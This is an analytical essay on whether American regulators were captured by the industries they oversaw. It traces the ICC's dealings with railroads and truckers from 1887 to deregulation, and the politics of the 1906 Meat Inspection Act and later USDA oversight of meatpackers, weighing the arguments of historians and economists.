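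Railroads fought these cases deliberately, and their victories left small shippers with less protection. This largely meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of industry action and intent. The commission, however, had not sided with the railroads. It kept defending its orders in court and asking Congress for more power. It also resisted the railroads on pooling, which they still wanted Congress to legalise. In May 1897 the trade journal Railroad Gazette printed a statement, evidently the commission's, opposing any pooling bill until Congress gave the commission the powers it was "supposed to have". The railroads had disabled the agency without capturing it, with the help of judges who had their own reasons for distrusting government control of prices.

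### Did early regulation steady the cartels?

Even if the commission failed to protect shippers, it may have helped the railroads by making their cartels more stable. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued this in *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), a study of the railroads that carried grain east from Chicago. Priest (2016), in *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900*, praises the book for detecting and measuring cheating on cartel prices, which shows up as a gap between the agreed rate and the rate shippers paid. MacAvoy found that the railroads kept closer to their agreed rates after 1887, and that cheating returned in the 1890s as the courts weakened the Act.

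This could happen because the short-haul clause made railroads more reluctant to start price wars until the Alabama Midland ruling weakened it. Prager's finding that railroad shares fell when courts restricted the commission fits this explanation. If both are right, the railroads lost money by winning their lawsuits. Each railroad gained from the freedom to set its own rates, whatever the others did, but the price wars resumed once they all had it.

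Thomas Ulen, another economist, disputed MacAvoy's starting point in the early 1980s, arguing that the eastern railroads had enforced their agreements fairly well before 1887 without government help. Later work on the railroads' cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, supports Ulen. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) estimate that in the cartel's stable periods between 1880 and 1886, its weekly mark-ups were about what a perfectly colluding group would have chosen. Its breakdowns followed mistaken expectations about grain prices in New York. If the railroads could already police themselves most of the time, the commission had less to add. The depression that began in 1893 may also explain some of the later cheating, because railroads short of traffic had more reason to cut prices.

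The commission did tolerate one kind of collusion. The 1887 Act banned pools but did not mention agreements on price, so in 1889 a group of western railroads formed the Trans-Missouri Freight Association to set rates together. According to Landry and Stone, the ICC approved the association's rates. The Justice Department sued under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and in March 1897 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the antitrust law applied to railroads. Glock writes in *Productive Railroad Cooperation* that the 1887 and 1890 laws together effectively banned the pools.

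MacAvoy's evidence shows at most that railroads profited from early regulation. To call that capture, a researcher would also have to show that the railroads caused the commission to apply the short-haul clause in a way that raised long-haul rates. But farmers had demanded the clause, and railroads went to court to escape it.

### 1906 to 1920: refusing the railroads

Congress rebuilt the commission's powers in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 banned rebates, which suited many railroads because the discounts had cost them money. Farmers and shippers, by contrast, pushed for the Hepburn Act of 1906, with President Theodore Roosevelt's support. It gave the ICC power to set maximum rates and barred railroads from carrying goods they had produced themselves, with an exception for timber that Wilson attributes to the industry's lobbyists. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission suspend a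 proposed rate while it investigated. It also deleted the phrase about similar circumstances that the Supreme Court had used against the short-haul clause.

The railroads soon asked for a general rate increase. The lawyer Louis Brandeis, representing the shippers, told the commission that the railroads could save $1 million a day through better management. In 1911 the commission refused the increase and set strict conditions for future requests. Over the next six years, it rejected most of what the railroads asked for, including most of a 5 percent increase that eastern railroads sought in 1914. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, notes that this was the only period in which the commission used its right to appoint a special counsel in general rate cases.

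The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission deprived the railroads of capital by refusing to let them raise rates. Wages, taxes and the price of materials were rising, and investors would not pay for new track and locomotives if railroads could not recover their costs. Martin blamed this lost investment for the congestion of 1917, which led the federal government to take over the railroads that December.

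A railroad's debts made the effect larger. Suppose a railroad has revenue of $100 million, operating costs of $70 million and interest payments of $20 million, which leaves $10 million for shareholders and new investment. If operating costs rise by 10 percent and rates stay the same, only $3 million is left. A 5 percent rate increase with no loss of traffic would raise that to $8 million. The rate increases the commission refused were small for shippers but could make a large difference to investors.

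Some evidence supports Martin's account, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that railroads controlled the ICC. Mullin found that several of the commission's decisions in these years lowered railroad share prices. When the government had to run the railroads itself, it raised freight rates by about a quarter within six months.

Martin blames the commission for too much. Huntington used indexes that C. E. Childe, a witness in a 1948 rate case, had compiled from government data. They show freight rates roughly in line with wholesale prices from 1908 to 1915. Wholesale prices rose sharply only in 1916, and the commission resisted large rate increases until March 1918. So the refusals of 1911 and 1914 did not make rail freight cheaper relative to other goods, though railroad costs may have risen faster than the general price level. Traffic was also growing, and the railroads' combined net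 earnings reached a record in 1916.

Investment also slowed for other reasons. The national network was nearly complete, and total mileage peaked in 1916. Some railroads had also wasted their investors' money. In 1914 the commission published a severe report on the New York, New Haven and Hartford, which had spent heavily on buying rival transport companies in New England. A more immediate cause of the 1917 congestion was that wartime freight arrived at eastern ports faster than ships could take it away, so loaded cars backed up along the lines. Better-funded railroads would have coped more easily, but probably still not well.

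It is implausible that the railroads had captured the ICC in these years. Martin's argument raises the possibility that shippers had, since Carpenter and Moss allow that a group other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator. Shippers had organised to get the Hepburn Act and to oppose the rate increases, so their intent is easy to show. Harm to the public is harder to show. Low freight rates also helped consumers, and the ICC's refusals to raise them harmed the public only if they cost the country more in lost investment than they saved it in freight charges. Martin made a serious case that they did for 1916 and 1917, and a much weaker one for the years before.

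### After 1920: Huntington's case

The Transportation Act of 1920 changed the commission's task. Congress told it to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on the value of their property. The commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates and approve pools. Congress also tried to help weaker railroads by taking part of the stronger ones' profits.

Huntington thought the commission's political position had changed as much as the law. He argued that an agency survives only if its political support outweighs the opposition. Before the First World War, the ICC relied on farmers, shippers and reform-minded presidents. Once it had ended the worst discrimination, farmers and shippers lost interest, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. The commission turned to the railroads, which by the 1930s constantly praised it,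 defended its independence and urged Congress to expand its powers. Huntington argued that they got favourable decisions in return.

The main evidence concerns freight rates. The commission last refused a general increase outright in 1926. The table compares freight rates with wholesale prices, both measured against their 1913 levels.

| Year | Freight rates (1913 = 100) | Wholesale prices (1913 = 100) | Freight rates relative to prices |
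|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1929 | about 165 | about 140 | 18 percent higher |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 15 percent higher |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 4 percent higher |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 1 percent lower |

The gap between freight rates and wholesale prices was widest in the Depression. By 1932 wholesale prices had fallen more than 30 percent from their 1929 level, while the commission had granted "emergency" increases that left freight rates slightly higher than in 1929. Huntington labelled this gap on a graph as the price of railroad support.

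The comparison depends heavily on its starting point. By 1913 the commission had been refusing increases for two years, and if Martin was right that rates were then too low, part of the later gap was a correction. Railroads also had costs that did not fall with the price of goods, especially interest on their debts, and many went bankrupt in the 1930s despite the increases. The 1920 Act is another possible explanation, since commissioners who had to provide a fair return would have raised rates whether or not they wanted the railroads' political support.

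The evidence on antitrust is stronger. In 1932 the major railroads west of the Mississippi made an agreement for settling disputes over rates. Members of the commission knew of it for eleven years but never made the railroads file it, though the Interstate Commerce Act required them to. The Justice Department learned of it only in 1943 and asked the railroads for a copy on April 9. They supplied one on April 14, filed the agreement with the ICC the same day, and cancelled it nine days later. Between 1935 and 1948 the department brought eleven major antitrust cases against companies the ICC regulated, and only one, against truckers, relied on information from the commission.

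In 1943 the commission also asked a senator to introduce a bill exempting rate agreements from antitrust prosecution, and it supported later versions alongside the railroads. Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act in 1948 over President Truman's veto. The act let railroads set rates together if the ICC approved their agreement, and the commission interpreted its new power generously.

### The replies to Huntington

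In a 1953 critique, Charles Morgan, an ICC research analyst writing in a personal capacity, objected that nobody could tell whom a decision favoured without looking at the reasons for it. He argued that refusing a rate increase that railroads needed for adequate service would not help the public, so approving one was not automatically a favour to the railroads. Morgan also listed decisions that railroads had fought. The commission had refused to allow special low rates for whole trainloads, and it had insisted on severe cuts in the capitalisation of bankrupt railroads. Railroads had also sought legislation to curb what they saw as the commission's generosity in granting operating rights to truckers.

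Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-Examined* (1953) that a few disagreements did not change the general pattern. He added that Morgan had mistaken a description of who benefited for a claim that the decisions were unwise. This reply defends his description but makes it weaker evidence of capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test depends on what the public interest was, and Huntington declined to argue that point. He also wrote that there had never been anything resembling a scandal or improper influence over particular cases.

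A third participant, the lawyer C. Dickerman Williams, used Huntington's theory of political support against him. Huntington wanted to put transport regulation under the Department of Commerce, where Williams had been general counsel. Williams cited a May 1953 newspaper report that the Secretary of Commerce favoured a bill to speed up decisions on railroad rate increases and that the ICC opposed it. By Huntington's reasoning, the department was now more dependent on the railroads than the commission was.

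Rate decisions after 1920 therefore remain an unproven case of capture. The Reed-Bulwinkle Act comes much closer to a proven one. The railroads and the commission had openly worked together for years to get it passed, and it moved policy away from the public interest if that interest lay in competition among railroads, as the antitrust laws assumed. A defender could still argue that joint rate-setting kept a shaky industry solvent, which was the aim Congress had set in 1920.

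### Trucking and the end of the ICC

Trucks took a growing share of freight in the 1920s and 1930s, and railroads wanted the ICC to regulate them. The commission acknowledged in 1932 that shippers were hardly asking for protection from high trucking charges. The demand came mainly from railroads, which wanted minimum rather than maximum rates for trucks. The commission still backed regulation, which the main farm organisations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 passed after railroad representatives had helped to draft trucking legislation and the American Trucking Associations had won a promise of a separate bureau within the ICC. According to Huntington, the commission later broke that promise.

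Under the Act, firms already operating could continue, but a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing firms could object. Permits often specified which goods a truck could carry and which routes it could use. At first the commission applied the Act in ways that helped the railroads. From 1937 to 1940 it required truckers, but not railroads, to justify competitive price cuts. In 1940 it let southern railroads reduce their rates on about 3,500 commodities to win back small shipments from trucks.

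By the 1960s the commission was also protecting other carriers from the railroads. Wilson describes how the Southern Railway developed a more efficient grain car and proposed to cut its rates by 60 percent. The commission objected that this would harm barges and allowed a cut of only 53.5 percent. The railroad won in the Supreme Court, but only after customers had paid higher rates for four years. In 1965 the commission stopped two railroads from matching a rate that barges and trucks already charged for carrying steel from Pittsburgh to Kentucky. An agency working for the railroads alone would have had no reason to make either decision. Both decisions are closer to Peltzman's model, in which a regulator divides the benefits among several groups.

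The economist Thomas Gale Moore concluded in *The Beneficiaries of Trucking Regulation* (1978) that regulation had benefited the owners of established trucking firms and their unionised drivers, most of whom belonged to the Teamsters. The owners' gains were visible in the price of permits, because a firm could often enter a route only by buying another firm's right to serve it. If a permit brought in $50,000 a year more than a trucker could earn in an open market, a buyer who wanted a 10 percent return would pay up to $500,000 for it. If anyone could enter, the extra profit would disappear and the permit would be worth almost nothing. A price well above zero therefore indicates that control of entry is keeping charges above their competitive level.

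In 1980 Congress made trucking permits much easier to obtain through the Motor Carrier Act and gave railroads more freedom over prices through the Staggers Rail Act. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms grew from about 18,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990. Permits that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars lost nearly all their value. In December 1980 the body that sets American accounting standards told trucking companies to write off whatever cost of the permits remained on their books. Some owners had recently bought their permits at full price, so they lost their investment without having earned the extra profits.

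Trucking charges fell substantially after deregulation. Wilson cites a 1989 Federal Trade Commission study which found that charges on deregulated routes were about 40 percent lower than on similar routes inside Texas, where the state still controlled rates. The routes differed mainly in regulation, so cheaper fuel or better trucks are unlikely to explain the gap. Wilson's speech also includes estimates that prices and costs fell by 35 to 75 percent, depending on the type of service, and that consumers gained more than $18 billion in 1996 dollars. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1987 that the pay premium for union drivers had also dropped, from about 50 percent to less than 30 percent.

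The results for railroads were less clear at first. *The Costs of Price Regulation*, a 1987 article, found that deregulation had neither lowered rail rates overall nor drawn much traffic from other kinds of transport. It estimated that rate regulation had cost only about $90 million a year, far less than earlier studies had assumed. With later data, a 1994 study that Wilson quotes found that rates for most commodities rose at first, but by 1988 deregulation had lowered most rates and raised none. Railroad profits grew after deregulation as railroads abandoned unproductive routes and cut labour costs. If the commission had been running a profitable cartel for the railroads in its last decades, ending its control should have lowered profits along with rates.

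Trucking regulation best satisfies Carpenter and Moss's test of any part of the ICC's record. Entry control harmed the public for decades, as measured by what shippers and consumers paid. Railroads deliberately sought the 1935 law, and established truckers then used their right to object to keep competitors out. The case also meets the definition of strong capture, since the public was better off once Congress removed most of the controls. Yet the firms that gained most had largely opposed the law at first, and the commission sometimes protected truckers from the railroads that had promoted it.

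The commission began to approve far more applications from new truckers in the late 1970s, before Congress acted. The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters both fought the 1980 law and lost. Under Stigler's theory, they should have had the advantage, because they were well organised and had billions of dollars at stake, against millions of scattered consumers.

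## Did the large meatpackers get the law they wanted in 1906?

The large Chicago meatpackers did not propose the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, and they fought the version that the Senate passed. In the final law, they won two points that mattered a great deal to them. Taxpayers would pay for inspection, and cans would carry no dates. They lost on other points, including the government's new power over how they built and cleaned their plants. They already knew federal inspection from a narrower 1891 law, which they had supported mainly to win back European customers.

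### Refrigerated beef and European import bans

Until the 1870s, railroads carried western cattle alive through Chicago to butchers in eastern cities. Only about half of each animal was edible, so the butchers paid to ship the waste too, and the cattle often lost weight or fell sick on the way. Gustavus Swift, Philip Armour and Nelson Morris instead slaughtered cattle in Chicago and sent the carcasses east in refrigerated cars. *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024) describes how they divided the slaughter of a cow among 157 men, which cut the time from nine hours to 35 minutes. Retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 percent a year between 1883 and 1889, several times faster than other consumer prices.

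Local butchers were losing customers to this "dressed beef" and claimed that it came from diseased animals. In 1889 they lobbied twenty state legislatures to require an inspection of the live animal before anyone could sell meat from another state. A carcass from Chicago could not meet such a rule, and Armour's company challenged it in court. Western ranchers thought the few large packers were holding down the price of cattle.

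The packers' main problem abroad was bans on American pork. Italy, France, Germany and other countries imposed them between 1879 and 1883, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, which people catch from a parasite in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The bans also protected European farmers from cheap imports, but some American pork did carry both diseases.

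The packers wanted a government certificate that would reassure foreign buyers. In 1883 Armour invited a government scientist to inspect hogs at his plant, and the next year a lobbyist for the packers proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' expense. But they did not want officials to have the power to quarantine cattle. In 1884, when Congress considered creating the Bureau of Animal Industry to fight livestock disease, Chicago's packers and stockyard interests led the opposition and called livestock contagion a "myth", according to *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2019). Congress passed a weakened bill and put the bureau in the USDA. Two years later, a contagious lung disease of cattle broke out a few miles from the centre of Chicago.

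### The 1891 Act

Congress passed a first law on inspecting meat exports in August 1890. The original bill would have put inspectors at the ports and required sixty days of curing for salted pork. A lobbyist for Armour's company persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago and to require it for salted meat only when the importing country demanded it. Germany and other governments kept their bans because nobody inspected the animals at slaughter.

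In March 1891 Congress required inspectors to examine animals for export before and after slaughter. The same inspection was optional for packers who sold meat across state lines, and the government paid for all inspections.

Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, ties this law closely to the Sherman Antitrust Act, passed eight months earlier, and traces both to complaints from local slaughterhouses and ranchers. In a survey of the research, *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, the economist Marc Law (2024) writes that the slaughterhouses wanted support for their claim that dressed beef was unwholesome, while the ranchers wanted to counter claims that their cattle were diseased. These aims conflicted, so inspectors could not satisfy both groups. Libecap found "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at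 the time, in a passage quoted on Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* page.

This explains why ranchers and butchers wanted a law in the same years, but it explains the content of the law less well. Congress made inspection compulsory only for exports and left it optional in the domestic market, the only one where local butchers competed. The law gave the packers more of what they had asked for than it gave their critics.

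The packers also gained from the law at first. Several European countries lifted their bans, and meat exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Newman reports that the inspection stamp let the Chicago packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for their products.

When inspectors condemned diseased carcasses, the inspected packers had to bear a loss that their uninspected competitors avoided. The Chicago packers secretly sold some condemned meat to Americans until Congress set penalties in 1895. According to Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), inspection covered 73 percent of the big packers' slaughter by 1904 but did not reach the smaller firms. The big packers therefore had a reason to want their smaller competitors inspected too.

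### From *The Jungle* to the final Act

Upton Sinclair, a socialist, wrote *The Jungle* to expose the treatment of packinghouse workers. When it appeared in February 1906, readers were more disturbed by its descriptions of their food, and meat sales fell. A USDA committee investigated and largely cleared the department's own inspectors. It accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact" and found no evidence for the novel's account of packers turning poisoned rats into food. President Roosevelt wanted an opinion from outside the bureau, so he sent Charles Neill, the Commissioner of Labor, and James Reynolds, a lawyer and former New York settlement house worker, to look again.

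*Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906) describes two and a half weeks of visits. The investigators rejected most of the statements people offered them and reported only what they had checked themselves. Workers kept fresh carcasses fairly clean up to the cooling room. Conditions were much worse where workers made sausages and canned food. They shovelled meat from filthy floors and stood in dirty shoes on the tables where they handled it. In one plant the investigators found a heap of dry scraps, pigskin and bits of rope that the man in charge planned to grind up for "potted ham".

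Government inspectors had no authority over any of this, because the 1891 Act covered only the animal's health at slaughter. The packers still labelled the cans as government-inspected, and added "Quality guaranteed".

In May, Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana drafted a much stricter law with help from Reynolds and the Secretary of Agriculture. On May 25 the Senate added it to the USDA's annual funding bill without opposition. In the House it went to the Committee on Agriculture, chaired by James Wadsworth, a wealthy New York rancher. William Lorimer of Chicago, a leading member, promised that the committee would never approve it. Roosevelt had been holding back the Reynolds and Neill report as a threat. When the House resisted the bill, he released the report on June 4.

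Thomas Wilson, general manager of Morris & Company, spoke for the large packers at the committee's hearings. He accepted as many inspectors as the government wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them", but was less willing to accept rules about cleanliness. In testimony reproduced by the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry statements about regulation, he questioned whether the Secretary of Agriculture should judge what was sanitary and warned that the Secretary's ideas about buildings might conflict with state, city and insurance rules.

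Wadsworth then introduced a substitute for Beveridge's bill. A lawyer for the National Live Stock Association drafted it on terms the packers could accept: the Treasury would pay for inspection, cans would have no dates, and packers could challenge the department's orders in court. Legal History Blog (2018) compares the dispute over court review to the one over the ICC's orders. The ICC's defeats in the 1890s had already shown how much power judges could take from a regulator. Roosevelt objected to the court clause, and the House dropped it but would not give way on payment or dates. The Senate yielded, and Roosevelt signed the law on June 30, the last day of the government's financial year. Holding out longer would have delayed the whole department's funding.

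| Issue | Beveridge's amendment (Senate) | What the large packers asked for | Act of 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Packers, through a fee on each animal | The Treasury | The Treasury, with $3 million a year |
| Dates on cans | Required | None | None |
| Scope of inspection | Meat for export or sale across state lines, including processed meat | The same, so long as it covered small competitors | The same; meat sold within one state was exempt |
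| Sanitation rules | Secretary of Agriculture decides | Limits on the Secretary's power | Secretary of Agriculture decides |
| Court review | No special right of appeal | A right to challenge the department's orders | No special right of appeal |

### Eight cents an animal

Roosevelt wanted the packers to pay for inspection through a fee on each animal, which he promised would never exceed 8 cents. In the message he sent with Reynolds and Neill's report, he wrote that he would have preferred the government to pay, but that Congress could then defeat the whole law by voting too little money for it, and would find this easy once the public had lost interest. Beveridge thought the packers should pay because they gained so much from inspection.

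The final Act dealt with part of Roosevelt's worry in another way, by making the $3 million permanent so Congress did not have to vote for it every year. The sum was also generous, since the government had never spent more than $800,000 before. But unlike income from a fee, it would not grow with the number of animals.

| Animals inspected in a year | Income from an 8-cent fee | Fixed appropriation | Appropriation per animal |
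|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $2 million | $3 million | 12 cents |
| 37.5 million | $3 million | $3 million | 8 cents |
| 50 million | $4 million | $3 million | 6 cents |

Under either arrangement, inflation would reduce the number of inspectors the money could fund. If inspectors' wages doubled, $3 million would pay for half as many, and so would the income from a fee capped at 8 cents. A fee also brings in less when slaughter falls, even though every plant that stays open still needs an inspector.

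The packers could easily have afforded the fee. An 8-cent fee on a steer that yields 500 pounds of beef would have been about a sixtieth of a cent per pound. If the premium Newman reports for inspected meat was also per pound, it was worth at least 62 cents on the same steer. Ranchers may have had as much reason as the packers to oppose the fee, since packers could have recovered it by paying less for cattle. Free inspection was a subsidy, but too small to explain much of the large packers' later success.

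### Kolko and Newman on the packers' motives

Kolko argued that the large packers were "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. He pointed out that the movement for federal inspection was twenty years older than *The Jungle*, and that Sinclair himself said the government had set up inspection at the packers' request. In Kolko's account, the packers disagreed with Beveridge only about payment and dates, and they won on both. In August 1906 the Secretary of Agriculture promised them the most severe inspection in the world, to "loud applause", according to the minutes.

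The packers' applause is weak evidence that they wanted the law, because it came after the law had passed. By then they needed to restore public confidence in their meat, and praising the new inspectors was an obvious way to do that. Kolko also argued that the Act would not have won so many votes in Congress if powerful packers had really opposed it. But a food scandal in an election year could have produced the same vote.

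Kolko's history of the packers' support for regulation is selective too. The packers wanted certificates for exports, but Olmstead and Rhode show that the packers fought the 1884 law on cattle disease. In 1906 they also resisted the Secretary of Agriculture's power over sanitation, an objection Kolko leaves out of his list.

Newman accepts Kolko's view that the Act helped the large packers but rejects the idea that they set out to get it. The packers were defending themselves against reformers, ranchers and rival butchers, and they turned a dangerous bill into a useful one. This explanation fits the events of 1906 much better, because the packers asked for changes to Beveridge's bill only after it had become a serious threat.

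The large packers could not simply keep the 1891 law. Roosevelt had warned that if Congress failed to act, he would stop them from using government inspection labels on canned products. A packer might therefore have preferred the final Act to both Beveridge's version and losing the labels, but still have liked the 1891 law best.

### What happened to small packers and exports

Newman argues from the Act's effects that it enriched the large packers, and the strongest evidence is how it treated small firms. The USDA could decide that a plant was too small to justify the cost of an inspector, and the plant then had to stop selling across state lines. Small packers also had to rebuild old plants and buy separate machinery for different products, while the large packers already had more modern facilities. According to Newman, interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910.

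Many of the missing firms probably had not closed. Kolko reports that the number of companies in the industry grew by 52 percent between 1899 and 1909, which would raise Newman's count of 1,080 firms in 1899 to about 1,640. Some of that growth came before the Act, but the two sets of figures are easiest to reconcile if many small packers stopped selling across state lines and kept selling locally, which did not require federal inspection.

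This also makes Newman's figures on market share harder to interpret. The large packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919. If they handled 60 of every 100 inspected animals, and small firms handling 13 of the others gave up inspection, the large packers would have 60 of the remaining 87, or 69 percent, without selling any more meat. Some of the increase was probably real, but the First World War had also brought enormous orders from European governments.

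The profit figures have a similar weakness. Armour's profits grew from 6 percent of its net worth in 1906 to over 9 percent in 1910, but 1906 was the year of the scandal, so almost any recovery would look large by comparison.

Newman also cites an industry estimate that the Act added 3 to 5 cents to the price of a pound of meat. If inspectors examined 30 million animals a year and each yielded 200 pounds, even 3 cents a pound would come to $180 million a year, sixty times the inspection budget. Condemned carcasses and plant improvements would have to account for the rest, which seems unlikely. The packers had a motive to exaggerate because consumers were complaining about meat prices.

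Exports did not improve as the packers' allies had expected. The banker George Perkins had told J. P. Morgan that the law would be "of very great advantage" to the packers because it gave them a government certificate they could use all over the world. But meat exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914. Newman blames *The Jungle*, but a novel seems unlikely to have kept foreign customers away for eight years. Growing demand at home may have left less meat to export.

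The evidence suggests that the 1906 Act hurt small packers more than large ones. Law points out that this would not prove capture if the public got safer meat in return.

### How dangerous was the meat?

Historians who favor the public-health account, including James Harvey Young in *Pure Food* (1989), see the Act as a response to a real hazard and to public anger about it. Critics reply that the hazard was small. Law and Libecap found little evidence that dressed beef or canned meat had caused widespread poisoning. Newman adds that Americans usually cooked their meat, and cooking kills the trichinosis parasite and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. Kolko and Libecap also thought large packers had too much to lose by selling bad meat.

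But someone with tuberculosis could hardly trace it to a particular sausage, and the packers who secretly sold condemned meat in the 1890s evidently thought the risk worth taking. People also ate some meat raw. Reynolds and Neill watched a worker with unwashed hands kneel among sausage meat that customers would eat uncooked.

The best evidence of a serious threat concerns tuberculosis in cattle, which can spread to people. *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) describes it as a growing danger to human health in 1900 and reports that one dealer exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease. However, much of the danger came through milk, which the Meat Inspection Act did not cover.

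Law also cites their later estimate that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease spread by ticks, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost. Texas fever does not infect people, so the estimate is evidence that the bureau's work on farms was worthwhile, but it does not show how many illnesses meat inspection prevented.

Even without that number, concern for public health best explains what was new in the Act. Congress extended inspection to sausages and canned food and gave the USDA power over sanitation. These were the main gaps Reynolds and Neill had found. Roosevelt said in his message that conditions were much worse for meat sold at home than for exports. Congress would have had little reason to address those conditions if the law had been meant mainly to help the packers sell abroad.

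### Applying the capture test

Carpenter and Moss's test gives different results for different clauses. The packers clearly worked to make the Treasury pay for inspection and succeeded, but it is hard to say that this harmed the public, because Roosevelt himself favoured public funding in principle. Extending inspection hurt small competitors, as the packers had hoped, but reformers wanted it too and would probably have got it without the packers' support.

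The law's failure to require dates on cans is the clearest sign of capture. The packers opposed dates because customers might refuse old cans that were still good to eat. Dates would have let customers judge old cans for themselves, but the packers' allies in the House kept the requirement out of the law. Beveridge spent several years trying to restore his defeated provisions, without Roosevelt's support.

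## How independent has meat regulation been since 1906?

Meat companies have lost several important fights with the USDA since 1906, mostly over safety and mostly after an outbreak or a scandal. The department has been much less willing to police how large packers treat the ranchers and farmers who supply them. Separate offices enforce separate laws on safety and competition, so a weak record on one is not much evidence about the other.

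### Daily inspection on the slaughter line

A plant may not slaughter animals for sale across state lines unless government inspectors are present. They look at the live animals first and set aside any that seem diseased. After slaughter they examine each carcass, traditionally at separate stations for the head, the internal organs and the body. They condemn what is unfit to eat and mark the rest "inspected and passed".

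A federally inspected plant can't legally sell meat without the Department of Agriculture's inspection mark, so an inspector who withholds the mark stops the plant from earning money. Inspectors can also slow or stop the line, and the department can withdraw them, which closes the plant. A meatpacker that objects has to go to court itself and loses sales until it wins, whereas a railroad in the 1890s could ignore the ICC until a court stepped in.

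Inspectors who spend years in one plant learn which drain backs up and which foreman cuts corners, so they depend less on what the company tells them. They also deal with the same managers every day. In 1971 federal prosecutors in Boston charged 40 meat inspectors with taking bribes, many of them small gifts of money or meat. The lawyer Peter Schuck wrote about the case in Harper's Magazine and described a rule book so detailed that full enforcement would have shut every plant. Inspectors had to decide which rules to enforce while working among people they knew well. This comes close to cultural capture, although inspectors would have needed that discretion even if the companies had offered them nothing.

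### How the packers came under the USDA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, investigated the five largest packers during the First World War. According to The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Meatpacking Industry*, the FTC found in reports from 1918 to 1920 that the packers fixed prices, rigged the weighing of livestock and used exclusive railroad contracts to restrict supply. It recommended that the government take over the stockyards and the refrigerated rail cars. Instead, the packers settled with the Justice Department in 1920, agreeing to sell their businesses outside meat and give up exclusive control of stockyards.

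The Packers and Stockyards Act followed in 1921. It banned "unfair, unjustly discriminatory, or deceptive" practices, gave enforcement to the Secretary of Agriculture and removed most of the packers' business from the FTC's jurisdiction. Ranchers, who were as much the USDA's constituents as the packers were, had wanted the law, and its ban was broader than ordinary antitrust law. Both facts weigh against seeing the transfer only as the packers' escape from a hostile regulator, although the packers had attacked the FTC's findings as biased and had good reason to prefer the USDA.

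The industry became less concentrated after 1920 and stayed that way for several decades, though the settlement may have contributed more to this than the Act. Today four companies control more than 80 percent of the American beef market. The Regulatory Review attributes the return to concentration to looser merger policy in the 1980s and to technology that made large plants far more efficient than small ones. Merger policy was mainly the Justice Department's responsibility, so concentration by itself is poor evidence that packers captured the USDA.

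### The 2006 audit

A January 2006 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, *Grain Inspection, Packers and Stockyards Administration's Management and Oversight*, provides better evidence of weak enforcement. It examined the USDA agency that then enforced the 1921 Act in a livestock market worth $90 billion a year. The agency had reported 1,842 investigations in fiscal 2005. According to the news story *IG Charges GIPSA Failed to Enforce Law*, auditors could not establish where staff had worked on 1,799 of them. Records were incomplete for more than half.

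The official in charge of the programme resigned shortly before the audit came out. Keane (2006), in *USDA's GIPSA reform*, reports that the inspector general considered the official guilty of gross mismanagement but not of a crime. The department had promised reforms after critical reviews in 1997 and 2000 but did not carry them out. Bertoni (2006), in *Packers and Stockyards Programs*, told the Senate that earlier reviews had found weaknesses in the agency's investigations and enforcement.

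An agency that investigated mostly on paper helped any packer that had violations to hide. That alone does not prove capture, because mismanagement could have produced the same record. The American Farm Bureau Federation's *Packers and Stockyards Act* argues instead that the Act lost force because the government kept moving responsibility for it between agencies and weakened its direct line to the Secretary. That could explain neglect under presidents of both parties, but not why the promised reforms failed twice. Senator Tom Harkin, who had asked for the audit, wanted to move some of the agency's work to another office, possibly in the Justice Department.

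### The fight over unfair-practices rules

Industry pressure is easier to document in the long dispute over what the 1921 Act prohibits. Several courts have held that a farmer must show harm to competition across the market, which one farmer can rarely do. The USDA proposed to change this in 2010, but meat companies lobbied against the plan. Congress then used annual spending laws from 2011 to 2015 to stop the department from finishing most of it. The department tried again in late 2016 but withdrew the new rules the following year. Olejnik reports in *USDA withdraws GIPSA rule on competitive injury, unfair practices* that several poultry industry groups welcomed the withdrawal.

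A third attempt, in June 2024, would have defined unfair conduct towards individual farmers as well as towards the market. Tom Vilsack, President Biden's Secretary of Agriculture, announced its withdrawal on January 16, 2025, four days before Biden left office, although The Regulatory Review presents this as a decision of the Trump administration. Halvorson, in *USDA Confirms Poultry Rule Will Not Be Finalized*, attributes the withdrawal to the short time remaining. Vilsack also argued that it would make it easier for the department to return to the subject later, according to Brownfield Ag News' *USDA withdraws Fair and Competitive Livestock and Poultry Markets’ rule*. The withdrawal pleased the industry, but that is weak evidence that the industry caused it.

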